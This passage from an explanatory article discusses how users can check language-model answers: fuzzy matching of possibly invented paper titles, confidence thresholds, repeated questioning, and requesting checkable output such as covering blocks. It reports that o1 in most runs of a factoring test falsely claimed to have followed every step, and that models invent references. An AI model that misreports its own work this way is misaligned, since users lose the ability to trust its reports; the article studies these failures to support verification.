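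All 931 papers in the test were real, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to invented ones. A search for an invented title may return the closest real paper. The program ignores common words such as "for" and rejects the result if the shared words make up less than 30% of all the different words in the two titles, which is a low limit. Suppose a model invents "New Bounds for Small Covering Designs" and the search returns the real "New constructions for covering designs". The titles share three of six words, or 50%, so the result passes and the model has to distinguish the two papers itself.

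### Do extra instructions help?

Users often ask a model how confident it is. The answer may help them decide what to check first, but it can't replace the check, because a model that relies on the Schönheim formula can report high confidence that four groups are enough.

Telling the model to abstain below a confidence threshold may prevent some guesses. But the models that Kalai et al. and Moon tested followed such thresholds poorly, so "answer only if you are 90% sure" doesn't guarantee answers that are right 90% of the time. If the exact covering number is unknown, the instruction should also let the model answer with the known bounds.

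Asking again can expose a random guess, especially in a new conversation, where the model doesn't have its first answer in context. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which models gave inconsistent authors for invented references but accurate ones for real references. But in an early test, ChatGPT repeated the same invented titles with different years and identifiers. A title repeated with the same authors and year is therefore stronger evidence than a repeated title alone, but neither proves that the paper exists.

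Asking the question again is even less useful when the model usually makes the same mistake. If it wrongly answers "four" 45% of the time, two independent attempts will both give "four" only about 20% of the time, so disagreement is likely to reveal the uncertainty. At 90%, both attempts will give "four" 81% of the time.

Asking the model to certify its own work has been the least reliable check. In most runs of the factoring test, o1 produced a false claim that it had followed every step. A more specific request can help, as it did when Sethi and colleagues made a model label its data retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. For a covering, the most useful thing to request is the list of blocks, because the user can test it even if the rest of the reply is false.
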